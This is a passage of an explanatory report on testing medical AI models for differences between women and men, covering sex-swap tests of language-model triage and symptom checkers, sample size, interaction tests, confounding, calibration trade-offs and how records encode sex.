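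As with the mislabelled X-rays, errors in the records can also make a model look worse for women than it is. Suppose instead that doctors had missed patients at random, so that the undiagnosed patients resembled the diagnosed ones and the model flagged 80% of them too. Its true sensitivity would be 80% in both sexes. But the evaluator, relying on the records, would count 32 correctly flagged women and 8 correctly flagged men as false alarms, giving apparent false positive rates of 13.0% in women and 10.8% in men. The evaluator might then raise the threshold for women to reduce these false alarms, and the model would miss more sick women.

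Some outcomes are less vulnerable to this problem. Hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone diagnosed the underlying disease. Researchers can identify kidney injury from creatinine levels without a doctor's diagnosis, but only if someone ordered the blood test. Cao's team excluded patients whose creatinine had not been tested, and if staff tested women less often during their stay, some of the women's injuries would be missing from the data. Researchers could check for this by testing a sample of women and men on a fixed schedule, whether or not their doctors suspected kidney injury.

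## Do language models give different medical advice when only the patient's sex changes?

Researchers often test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by describing the same case to a model twice, changing only the patient's sex, and comparing the answers. Unlike all the comparisons of X-ray and records models, this method doesn't require an answer key, such as a hospital diagnosis.

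Changing only the patient's sex is a cheap test that needs no real patients. It shows whether the stated sex affects the answer, but not which answer is better. It also doesn't measure how accurate the model is for real women, whose cases may differ from men's in more than the stated sex.

*Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of eight symptom checkers, which are programs that suggest causes for a user's symptoms. It used the details of 100 real patients who had had heart attacks, 24 of them women. On average, the checkers listed a heart attack among their first five suggestions for 82% of the men and 67% of the women. They did worst for the five women with atypical symptoms, listing a heart attack first in only 4 of 40 attempts. The women were eight years older than the men on average,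 which may explain part of the gap.

One of the eight symptom checkers did not ask for the patient's sex, so it would pass any test that changes only that detail. It could still miss more heart attacks in women than in men if women's symptoms were less typical.

### One set of symptoms, 630 answers

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) reports the largest differences. Wong wrote a message from a patient who had had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots before the eyes. Wong asked three models to diagnose the patient and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Six versions of the message described a male or female patient aged 25, 38 or 65, and a seventh gave an age of 38 and no sex. Language models generate words partly at random, so Wong sent each version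 to each model 30 times, for a total of 630 responses.

The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room:

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
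| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At 25 the gap was statistically significant for all three models. At 38 it was significant only for Gemini, and at 65 there was no gap. The models rated the symptoms about equally severe in every version, at 7 to 9 out of 10.

Wong attributes the gap to the models diagnosing young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure around the brain with no identifiable cause. IIH affects five to nine times as many women as men, mostly women of childbearing age, and doctors usually manage it through outpatient appointments. Gemini diagnosed it in all 30 answers about the 25-year-old woman. For men, the models more often suggested a possible tumour or other mass, which would be a reason to go to hospital at once. IIH is rare at 65, so if Wong is right, the gap should close by that age.

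The details only partly fit this account. Gemini diagnosed IIH in 23 of the 30 answers about the 25-year-old man and sent him to the emergency room in 7, as Wong's account predicts. But when the man was 38, it diagnosed IIH in only 8 answers and still sent him to the emergency room in only 10. Claude named IIH in every answer about 25-year-olds of both sexes, although nearly all its answers about the man also mentioned a possible mass. Claude diagnosed the 38-year-old woman with IIH in 26 of 30 answers and sent her to the emergency room every time. The diagnosis alone therefore doesn't determine the advice. Wong could test the account more directly by asking the models how urgent the case is before asking for a diagnosis.

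The closing of the gap at 65 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Claude and GPT recommended the emergency room for every 65-year-old, so no difference between women and men could appear.

The main limitation is that Wong tested only one set of symptoms. Thirty answers to one message measure how consistently a model responds to that message, not how it would treat 30 different women. The symptoms also match a disease that mostly affects young women, so a gap was more likely than it would be for a broken wrist, for example. The three-way choice may exaggerate the gap, because many of the answers that sent women to a doctor's appointment called for "urgent evaluation". The models also had to answer at once, so they couldn't ask about the patient's weight or medicines, which might have mattered more than sex.

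Wong chose cheaper models, reasoning that companies are likely to use them in triage products. The results may not hold for larger or newer models. Repeating the test on a newer model would be easy because Wong published the code and prompts, and the test takes only 210 short requests per model.

### Thousands of emergency records

Differences are much smaller across a wide range of cases. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took 9,346 records from a Boston emergency department and made a second version of each with the patient's sex changed. They added invented first names to match, since the records had none. Five models then rated each case on the five-level urgency scale that US triage nurses use.

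All five models often gave the two versions different ratings, but some of these differences were random. When Young and Matthews sent the same 500 cases to Gemini-3-Flash twice, the rating changed 0.4% of the time. They didn't repeat this check for the other models, but another experiment gives a rough substitute. They removed the name, age and sex from every case, which should have made the two versions identical.

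| Model | Rating changed | Female version less urgent, for each male version less urgent | Rating changed with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Ratings from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed about as often or more often when the models had no information about the patient's sex. Unless some trace of it remained in the text, those changes must be random. A high rate of changed ratings is therefore poor evidence of bias, although Young and Matthews had set a limit of 5% for random variation in advance.

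The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes should favour women and men equally. DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the male version as less urgent in about 4%. Gemini showed a smaller difference in the same direction, Nemotron showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, and the other two models showed no clear difference. Young and Matthews also cite a study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, in which a language model gave patients a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the text presented them as female.

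When Young and Matthews changed only the patient's sex, instead of changing the name as well, Gemini's lean disappeared and DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.57. Telling the models to ignore demographics did not reliably help. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, and Mistral's ratings changed in 34% of pairs, up from 13% without the instruction.

ChatGPT Health showed no clear difference by patient gender. OpenAI launched the product in January 2026 to advise the public on health questions, and a team at the Icahn School of Medicine published the first independent safety evaluation the next month (Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026)). In 960 responses, the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, and the patient's gender had no significant effect (epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026)). However, the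 confidence intervals did not rule out differences large enough to matter to patients (TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52 of true emergencies* (2026)).

### Labels other than female and male

In one of the largest tests of this kind, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income. They also recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

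These results provide little evidence about whether advice differs between women and men. The gender differences in an earlier, smaller version of the study, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, concern transgender patients. The study compared labelled cases with a case that had no label, so mentioning an irrelevant detail may itself have changed the advice. For example, most of the models recommended a mental health assessment for a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a box, whether the patient was described as gay or heterosexual.

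Reviews can make the evidence look more uniform than it is. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 93.7% of 16 studies found gender bias. Wong misquotes this figure as a share of models. Some of those studies tested tasks that have little to do with medical advice, such as writing recommendation letters.

### When nobody states the patient's sex

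In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models associate certain cases with one sex. They wrote 50 cases in which they judged that the patient's sex should not affect the first steps of diagnosis. They left out the patient's sex and required four models to answer "male" or "female". OpenAI's model chose "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek's 61%, Anthropic's 59% and Google's 36%. All four always chose "female" for psychiatry cases and "male" for cardiology cases.

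When the models could decline to answer, OpenAI's declined every time, Anthropic's 84% of the time, Google's 80% and DeepSeek's 58%. Much of the apparent assumption about the patient's sex therefore came from forcing the models to choose. A model that declines to guess may still associate a case with one sex, but this experiment can't show whether that affects its advice.

Depression and anxiety are at most about twice as common in women, but even if women were only 60% of patients, guessing "female" every time would give the most correct answers. The mismatch between that ratio and the models' answers therefore doesn't show that the models were repeating stereotypes, as Tsintsiper and colleagues argue it does. The 50 cases also covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one case.

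The team then stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The woman's and man's lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. The lists were still similar, with an average overlap (shared diagnoses divided by all distinct diagnoses across both lists) of 0.66 to 0.78. Two lists that share four of their five diagnoses score 0.67. Tsintsiper and colleagues don't report how much the lists varied when the sex stayed the same, so we can't tell how much of the difference was random. Some of it probably was, because the overlap for OpenAI's model fell from 0.76 to 0.50 when they raised its randomness setting.

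### Symptom checkers and heart attacks

Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, ran a changed-sex test on three commercial products in March 2026. They entered the same symptoms for "John" and "Jane", both in their forties. One heart attack case included chest pressure, and the other had symptoms such as fatigue, jaw ache and nausea, a pattern that doctors associate more with women. The table shows where a heart attack came in each product's list, or the likelihood the product gave for it:

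| Product | With chest pressure: man | With chest pressure: woman | Without: man | Without: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel Healthcare | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Docus AI | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Ada Health | 1st (5 in 10) | 1st (4 in 10) | 3rd (6 in 100) | 5th (3 in 100) |

Isabel Healthcare's two results point in opposite directions. Docus AI gave contradictory explanations for its ratings, telling John that such atypical symptoms occur "especially in males" and Jane that they occur "especially in women". It also called immediate attention "crucial" for John but prompt evaluation only "important" for Jane.

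Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered each case once per profile and always tested John first, so they can't separate the effect of sex from random variation or testing order. They present the results as hypotheses for larger studies. The contradictory explanations still give evaluators a reason to check a product's text as well as its ratings, since a plausible explanation may not reflect how the product reached its answer.

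### Summaries of care records

Language models also summarise records for staff, and a summary can affect care even if it recommends nothing. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 social workers' descriptions of older people in London, made a female and a male version of each, and had four models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the sexes. For men, Google's Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health and 8% more related to mental health.

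Some of the paired summaries differ in ways that could matter. In one pair, the man's summary described a hospital visit after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman found few invented diagnoses, so the differences arose mostly because the models left out facts about women. Rickman did not test whether the summaries would change anyone's care, and both models date from 2024.

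This is the easiest case to judge because the two records contained the same facts. No difference in disease rates between the sexes could justify leaving a diagnosis out of the woman's summary.

### When is a different answer right?

Advice is harder to judge because many diseases are more common in one sex. Suppose a hospital sees young adults with the symptoms in Wong's test, and 10 men and 10 women have a tumour, while 10 men and 80 women have IIH. Among these patients, the chance of a tumour is 50% for a man and 11% for a woman. A model is therefore correct to list IIH first for the woman and give her a lower chance of a tumour.

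Whether she should get different advice depends on how much risk justifies a trip to the emergency room. If a 5% chance of a tumour is enough, both patients should go, but if the threshold is 20%, only the man should. If IIH itself needs same-day care because it can permanently damage sight, both should go whatever the chance of a tumour. Khan and Paasche-Orlow similarly argue that advice about heart attacks should depend on the patient's absolute risk, not just on which sex has them more often.

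This distinction also weakens the finding that diagnosis lists differ by sex. Tsintsiper and colleagues chose cases in which doctors should take the same first steps for women and men, but they asked the models which diagnoses were likeliest. The correct order of diagnoses can differ by sex even when the first steps should be the same.

Wong argues that the headache symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. However, Wong did not compare the models' advice with doctors' and concedes that the study can't show whether the rate for men or for women is closer to correct. If Wong is right about the urgency, Gemini's advice was also not urgent enough for most of the young men, since it sent only 23% of them to the emergency room. A model that sent nobody there would pass the changed-sex test because it treated both sexes the same, even though its advice would be worse for both.

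Doctors' and nurses' decisions are the most convenient standard, but they may contain the bias that researchers are looking for. The five models in *EQUITRIAGE* matched the nurses' exact rating only 35% to 44% of the time, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the model or the nurse was wrong. Cecula points out in *Are we evaluating LLMs properly, especially for women's health?* that experts reviewing the answers can also disagree about when to send someone to hospital.

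Young and Matthews also checked the ratings against hospital admissions. DeepSeek had the strongest lean against women in the changed-sex test, but its ratings were close to calibrated by sex: among patients given the same rating, the shares of women and men admitted differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Women may have needed admission less often than men with the same recorded symptoms, or the hospital's doctors may have been too slow to admit women. Admission figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

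A final diagnosis is a better standard, but only if the test includes people who turn out to be healthy. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* describes a test that gave GPT-4o the notes of 50 real heart patients, with the sex changed in one version, and compared its suggestions with the discharge diagnoses. Accuracy differed significantly by sex in 11 of the 50 cases, and the model did worse on the female versions for conditions including coronary artery disease and abdominal aortic aneurysm. But these aneurysms are much more common in men, so an accurate model should rate them less likely in a woman with the same notes. Testing only patients who have the disease lowers the model's score for doing this and doesn't measure the false alarms it avoids.

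To find out whether a 25-year-old woman with Wong's symptoms should get different advice from a man, researchers would need to follow women and men who report those symptoms, give them all the same tests, and count how many of each sex needed care that day. They could then compare each sex's risk with a threshold doctors chose beforehand.

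## How can a real sex difference in performance be told from chance or confounding?

Several of the gaps in the previous sections were measured in very few women. The veterans' kidney test included about 19 women with severe injury, and a typical test of the heart failure model included about ten women who died. With so few patients, a gap can easily arise by chance. Even a gap too large to be chance may not come from the model, because the women and men in a test can differ in age, how ill they are or which hospital treated them.

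### How many sick women and men does a test need?

Evaluators can calculate in advance how many patients they need to detect a gap of a given size. They usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gap is real, and accept a 5% risk of such a result if there is no gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the model's true sensitivities in women and men, the number of sick patients needed of each sex is

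n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. For sensitivities of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or 196. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more patients because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Only sick patients count towards this number. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the group with fewer sick patients sets the limit. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 196 sick women requires testing about 3,900.

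| True sensitivities | Sick patients needed, each sex | All patients needed, each sex, if 5% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 196 | about 3,900 |
| 80% and 88% | 326 | about 6,500 |
| 80% and 85% | 902 | about 18,000 |

The invented hospital in the first section falls well short of this, with only 100 sick patients of each sex. The 95% confidence interval for its 8-point gap in sensitivity runs from about −2 to 18, so the model may not miss a larger share of cases in women than in men. If the true gap were 8 points, a test of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. The 7-point gap in false positive rates is much more certain, with an interval of about 4 to 10, because the hospital tested 900 healthy patients of each sex.

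A test on 15 sick women can establish very little. If the model flags 12 of them, its observed sensitivity is 80%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 20 percentage points. A method better suited to small samples gives an interval of about 55% to 93%. One more missed case would lower the observed sensitivity to 73%.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many patients are needed to test a model that predicts which hospital patients with Covid-19 will deteriorate. If 43% deteriorate, as expected, measuring the model's AUROC to within 0.05 would take 347 patients, including 149 who deteriorate. With 347 women and 347 men, the margin of error for the gap between their AUROCs would be about 0.07, which is wider than most of the AUROC gaps in the previous sections.

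Checking calibration takes even more patients. Riley and colleagues calculated that 949 patients were needed to check whether the Covid-19 model's predictions were too extreme or not extreme enough. They also simulated tests of 100 patients each, using a model whose predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the apparent risk varied between about 0% and 30% across tests. A hospital that drew separate calibration curves for 100 women and 100 men could therefore see two very different curves even if the model were perfectly calibrated for both.

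### Why the gap is harder to measure than the average

The standard error of an estimate measures how far it typically falls from the true value. Suppose a test includes N sick patients, half of them women, and the model has the same sensitivity, p, in both sexes. The standard error of the overall sensitivity is σ/√N, where σ = √(p(1 − p)). Each sex has N/2 patients, so the variance (the square of the standard error) of the sensitivity estimate for each sex is 2σ²/N. The variance of the difference between the two estimates is the sum of their variances, 4σ²/N, so the standard error of the difference is 2σ/√N, twice that of the overall sensitivity.

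With 400 sick patients, half of them women, and a sensitivity of 80% in both sexes, the margin of error is 3.9 percentage points for overall sensitivity, 5.5 for each sex and 7.8 for the difference between the sexes. If only 6% of the sick patients are women, the margin for the difference is about 4.2 times the overall margin instead of twice.

The margin of error doubled in the invented heart-attack trial for the same reason. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) gives the algebra. A treatment's average effect compares two halves of the participants and has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The difference in effects between two equal groups involves four quarters, which raises the standard error to 4σ/√N.

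Gelman gets from there to 16 by assuming that the difference between the groups is half as large as the average effect. A quantity half the size with twice the standard error takes 4², or 16, times as many people to detect with the same power. If the difference is as large as the average effect, four times as many people are enough. A model test has no average effect to compare the gap with, so only the doubling of the standard error applies. Evaluators have to decide how small a gap would matter to patients.

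Even experienced researchers can overlook the doubling. A 2026 trial protocol, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, uses the same sample size formula to plan a trial of a fertility treatment in about 860 men, which gives roughly 80% power to detect an average benefit of 10 percentage points. The protocol also describes the trial as large enough to detect a 10-point difference in benefit between two groups of patients. The same formula gives only about 30% power for that comparison, even if the two groups are equal in size.

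Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they detect. Suppose the true sensitivities are 80% and 85% and a test includes 100 sick patients of each sex. The observed gap must exceed about 10.5 points to be statistically significant, so any significant gap in the expected direction will be more than twice the true one. Journals and reporters may then publicise the exaggerated figure, while the roughly 85% of tests without a significant result appear to show no difference.

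### What the data cost

Most model tests reuse existing records, so including another 10,000 patients may require little more than extra computing time. An existing dataset has a fixed size, but evaluators can still calculate how precise its results will be, and Riley and colleagues recommend doing so before paying for access.

But reliable labels can be expensive. Testing 3,900 women and 3,900 men for a disease visible on X-rays would require about 15,600 readings if two radiologists checked every image. Checking only the patients whom the model flagged would cost less, but the radiologists would not find the cases it missed. Outcomes that hospitals record anyway, such as deaths, cost much less to use. Evaluators can also add patients by combining data from several hospitals.

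### Common mistakes

Some reviews of drug trials compared separate significance tests for women and men instead of testing whether the effect differed between the sexes, and tests of AI tools can repeat the mistake. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Suppose an AI tool raises the share of cancers that doctors find from 70% to 80% in both sexes, in a study of 800 men and 200 women with cancer. Half of each sex are examined with the tool and half without it. The same improvement is significant for the men (p = 0.001) but not for the women (p = 0.10), only because the study included four times as many men.

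Statisticians call a test of the difference itself a test of interaction, and many researchers don't run one. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* cites four reviews of clinical trials, and the share of trials that reported such a test ranged from 6% to 43% across the reviews.

Biologists often claim that a treatment or another factor affects males and females differently without adequate statistical evidence. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021) examined 147 articles from 2019 that included both sexes and analysed data by sex. Researchers made this kind of claim in 53 of the articles, but only 16 of the 53 presented a significant test of interaction. In 24, the researchers had analysed each sex separately and compared the results. In another seven, they had compared treated males with treated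 females and ignored the untreated animals or people.

These errors tended to produce claims of difference. Of the articles that drew a conclusion without a test of interaction, 88% claimed that the sexes responded differently. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney caution that a proper analysis might have supported these claims. Researchers may also have missed real differences. In 54 articles they combined the sexes for at least some analyses, and in nearly half of those they hadn't first checked for a difference. Most of the studies were of animals, so the figures don't show how often people who test AI models make these mistakes. But if results had to be published by sex, many more people would be in a position to make them.

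Making many comparisons also produces false findings. One team in the 2021 review compared males and females 90 times and found five significant differences, about as many as chance would produce. An evaluator who checks a chest X-ray model for 13 conditions on three measures makes 39 comparisons. Even if the model performs identically in both sexes, about two of these will be significant on average, and the chance of at least one is 86% if the comparisons are independent.

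A simple remedy is to choose one main measure before looking at the data, based on the decision the model supports. For sepsis alerts, Roy and colleagues choose the share of missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because patients with sepsis can die if treatment is delayed. Evaluators who want to test all 39 comparisons can use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with a threshold of 0.05/39, the second with 2 × 0.05/39, and so on. They then find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and count that result and all those before it as significant. This limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results to 5%, but makes real gaps harder to detect, so evaluators should publish all 39 estimates and not just the significant ones.

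Evaluators can also mistakenly treat each image as if it came from a different patient. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this error by resampling whole patients. If each patient has nine X-rays and the correlation between the model's errors on any two X-rays from the same patient is 0.5, then 900 X-rays contain only as much information as 180 from different patients.

People often read "not significant" as "equal". *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that tests of interaction can give "a false sense of consistency" because few trials are large enough for them. Roy and colleagues make a similar point about audits of AI models. Auditors may find no gap because none exists, because they looked in the wrong place, or because they tested too few patients, and the printed result looks the same in each case. In their synthetic data, the number of diseases with a significant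 gap depended less on the size of the gap than on how it compared with the smallest gap the audit could detect.

To show that a model performs about equally well in both sexes, an evaluator should first decide what gap would be too small to matter, say 5 percentage points of sensitivity. The evidence supports rough equality only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5 points. At a sensitivity of 80%, that takes about 490 sick patients of each sex, even if the observed gap is zero.

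### When women and men differ in other ways

A larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make the women and men in the test more alike. Suppose a model finds 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, whatever the patient's sex. If 30 of 100 sick women and 70 of 100 sick men have severe disease, the model finds 69 of the women's cases and 81 of the men's. This 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in severity, and testing more patients would only measure it more precisely.

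Severity is a confounder here, meaning a factor that differs between the sexes and also affects how well the model performs. Age, scanner type and hospital can be confounders too. For example, Lotfinia and colleagues found significant AUROC gaps by sex in 28 of 117 chest X-ray models when they combined data across hospitals, but in none when they calculated the gap within each hospital and averaged the results. Adding hospitals to get a larger sample can therefore create a gap that does not appear at any single hospital.

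To check for confounding, Pfohl and colleagues propose weighting the test patients so that women and men together have the same mix of severity as the women alone. The evaluator then compares the model's performance in this weighted group with its performance in the women. In the example, the weighted group is 30% severe and 70% mild, so its sensitivity is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60%, or 69%. That equals the women's sensitivity, so severity explains the whole gap.

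The unadjusted figures still matter because the model misses 31 of the 100 sick women and 19 of the 100 sick men, and attributing the difference to milder disease doesn't help the women it misses. The adjusted comparison shows only that the model performs equally well for women and men whose disease is equally severe, so improving it for mild cases would help more than adjusting it by sex.

Which factors an evaluator should adjust for depends on how the sexes differ. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple situations. The last column of the table applies to a model that doesn't use the patient's sex:

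| How women and men differ | Example | What accounts for the performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs differ, but the same inputs mean the same risk | The men are older | Adjusting for the inputs |
| The disease is more common in one sex but looks the same in both | More of the men are sick | Comparing sick women with sick men, and healthy women with healthy men |
| The disease is equally common but looks different | Women have less typical symptoms | Neither adjustment |
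| The same inputs mean a different risk | An unrecorded cause is more common in men | Neither adjustment |

In the last two situations, knowing a patient's sex generally improves predictions, so a gap that remains after adjustment may be a reason to include sex as an input to the model.

Adjustment can also hide a real fault. Suppose a model performs badly for young patients because its developers trained it on too few of them, and the women in the test are younger than the men. Adjusting for age would make the gap between women and men disappear, even though training on more young patients might have fixed it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a badly fitted model from patients who are inherently harder to assess. Adjusting for a blood test would be a similar mistake if the disease changed women's results less than men's, because the women would only appear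 to have milder disease.

Evaluators can match patients on a few recorded characteristics, such as age and hospital, but matching them on a whole X-ray image would not work. If the image reveals the patient's sex, almost no man's image resembles a woman's, so the weighted group would consist almost entirely of women, and the performance gap would disappear however badly the model performed.

Pfohl and colleagues checked their method on simulated data and on US census data about income and health insurance, but not on medical records. They also assumed that the labels were correct and the patients representative. If doctors miss more cases in women than in men, weighting the recorded diagnoses will not recover the missed cases.

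### Why a calibrated model can have unequal error rates

A gap in error rates can remain even if the sample is huge, the labels are correct and the predicted risks are accurate for both sexes. For example, a model might give every patient a risk of either 10% or 60%. The predictions are exactly right for both sexes, and the hospital flags everyone with a risk of 60%.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
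| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Given a 10% risk | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, sick | 80 | 60 |
| Given a 60% risk | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, sick | 120 | 240 |
| All sick patients | 200 | 300 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 23% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both women and men but misses 40% of women's cases and 20% of men's. The disease is less common in women, so fewer of them have a high predicted risk, and a larger share of their cases occurs among patients with a low predicted risk.

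The hospital could raise the women's sensitivity to 80% by also flagging half of the 800 women with a 10% risk. That would find 40 more cases but cause 360 more false alarms, raising the women's false positive rate from 10% to 55%. Doctors would then act on a 10% risk in some women but not in any men. If missed cases and false alarms do the same harm in both sexes, there is no medical reason to treat the same risk differently.

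Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is general. They asked whether a model could be calibrated in two groups and also give the same average score to the sick patients in both groups and the same average score to the healthy patients in both. Call the average score of healthy patients x and that of sick patients y. In a calibrated model, the average score in each group equals the share of the group who are sick. With the disease rates in the table, this means

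0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for women

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 for men

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every healthy patient gets a score of 0 and every sick patient a score of 1. Unless the model predicts perfectly, then, all three conditions can hold only if the disease is equally common in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can all hold approximately only if the prediction is nearly perfect or the disease rates are nearly equal. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) reached a similar conclusion about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

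Recalibrating a model for each sex won't reliably equalise its error rates. In 48 runs on synthetic patients, Roy and colleagues measured the gap between groups in sensitivity and in false positive rate, and took the larger of the two. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced that gap in all 48 runs, while recalibrating the scores for each group reduced it in only 19.

These results don't make every gap acceptable. A model that gave every woman the average risk for women would be calibrated but useless to them, because it couldn't distinguish sick women from healthy ones. If disease rates differ, an evaluator should first check calibration in each sex, then check whether the model ranks patients by risk as well among women as among men. AUROC is an imperfect measure of ranking because it also depends on the mix of patients. If the predictions are calibrated and the ranking is about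 equally good among comparable women and men, unequal sensitivity is weak evidence of a fault.

### What a results table should contain

A sound results table would give the number of patients of each sex and how many had the disease, followed by sensitivity, false positive rate, AUROC and calibration for each sex. Every figure needs a confidence interval, and so does the difference between the sexes. For the invented hospital in the first section, the table would look like this:

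| | Women | Men | Difference, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| With the disease | 100 | 100 | |
| Flagged, with the disease | 80 | 88 | |
| Sensitivity | 80% (71 to 87) | 88% (80 to 93) | 8 points (−2 to 18) |
| Flagged, without the disease | 90 | 153 | |
| False positive rate | 10% (8 to 12) | 17% (15 to 20) | 7 points (4 to 10) |
| AUROC | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.96) | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.96) | 0 (−0.04 to 0.04) |
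| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | 1.25 (1.04 to 1.51) | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00) | −0.42 (−0.70 to −0.14) |

The table should also give the age, severity of illness, hospital and scanner type of the women and men, and show the adjusted gap next to the unadjusted one. The notes should state the decision threshold, who or what supplied the labels, and whether the patients had more than one image each. They should also name the main measure the evaluators chose in advance and say how many comparisons they made.

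Evaluators should publish the counts from small tests too, because reviewers can pool them, as they did with the heart trials. If 20 hospitals with 15 sick women each publish their counts, and the model performs about equally well in each, a reviewer can combine the results for all 300 women and measure the model's sensitivity to within about 4.5 percentage points.

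## Should evaluators record sex, gender or a more specific trait?

To report a model's results separately for women and men, evaluators need to sort patients into those two groups. They usually rely on the "sex" field in hospital records, which not all hospitals fill in the same way. Even a correct entry may be a poor guide to the traits that affect the model's performance, such as hormone levels, muscle mass or heart size.

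### What the sex field may hold

*Checking assumptions* says that sex is usually "measured" by looking at a baby's genitals at birth or on an ultrasound scan. Hospitals may copy that result into their records, but they also use other sources. *Sex trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022) explains that US record systems before the 2010s generally had a single field with two options, and the entry could come from the patient, an insurance record or front-desk staff. Many transgender people have also changed the sex on their legal documents so that doctors would treat them appropriately.

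Suppose an evaluator's data include a transgender woman, meaning a woman whose sex assigned at birth was male, and she has taken oestrogen for years. Her place in the results depends on what the field holds:

| What the field holds | Where the evaluator counts her | What the evaluator can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Sex assigned at birth | With the men | That her hormone levels may be closer to most women's |
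| Sex after a legal change | With the women | That she probably has a prostate |
| Her own answer on a form | Depends on how she read the question | Whether she gave her sex at birth or her gender |
| A clerk's guess | Depends on her name or appearance | Whether anybody asked her |

Albert and Delano call this uncertainty "sex confusion". They examined 28 machine learning papers based on health records, and almost all used a male/female field. Few checked how well the model performed for each sex or gender. In an earlier version of their article, they wrote that none of the machine learning papers they found explained how the data on sex was gathered.

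Some papers also called the sex field "gender". One model of suicide risk used "gender" as a predictor, but the hospital system that supplied the records only began collecting gender identity in 2017, the year the paper came out, so the researchers had probably used the ordinary sex field. This matters especially for suicide, because transgender people have a much higher risk and the model could not identify them.

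### What wrong entries do to the results

Random typing errors in patients' recorded sex have little effect on the measured gap between women and men if the data contain about as many women as men. Suppose a model finds 80% of women's cases and 90% of men's, and clerks enter the wrong sex for 2% of patients. The evaluator would measure 80.2% and 89.8%, so the gap would shrink only from 10 percentage points to 9.6.

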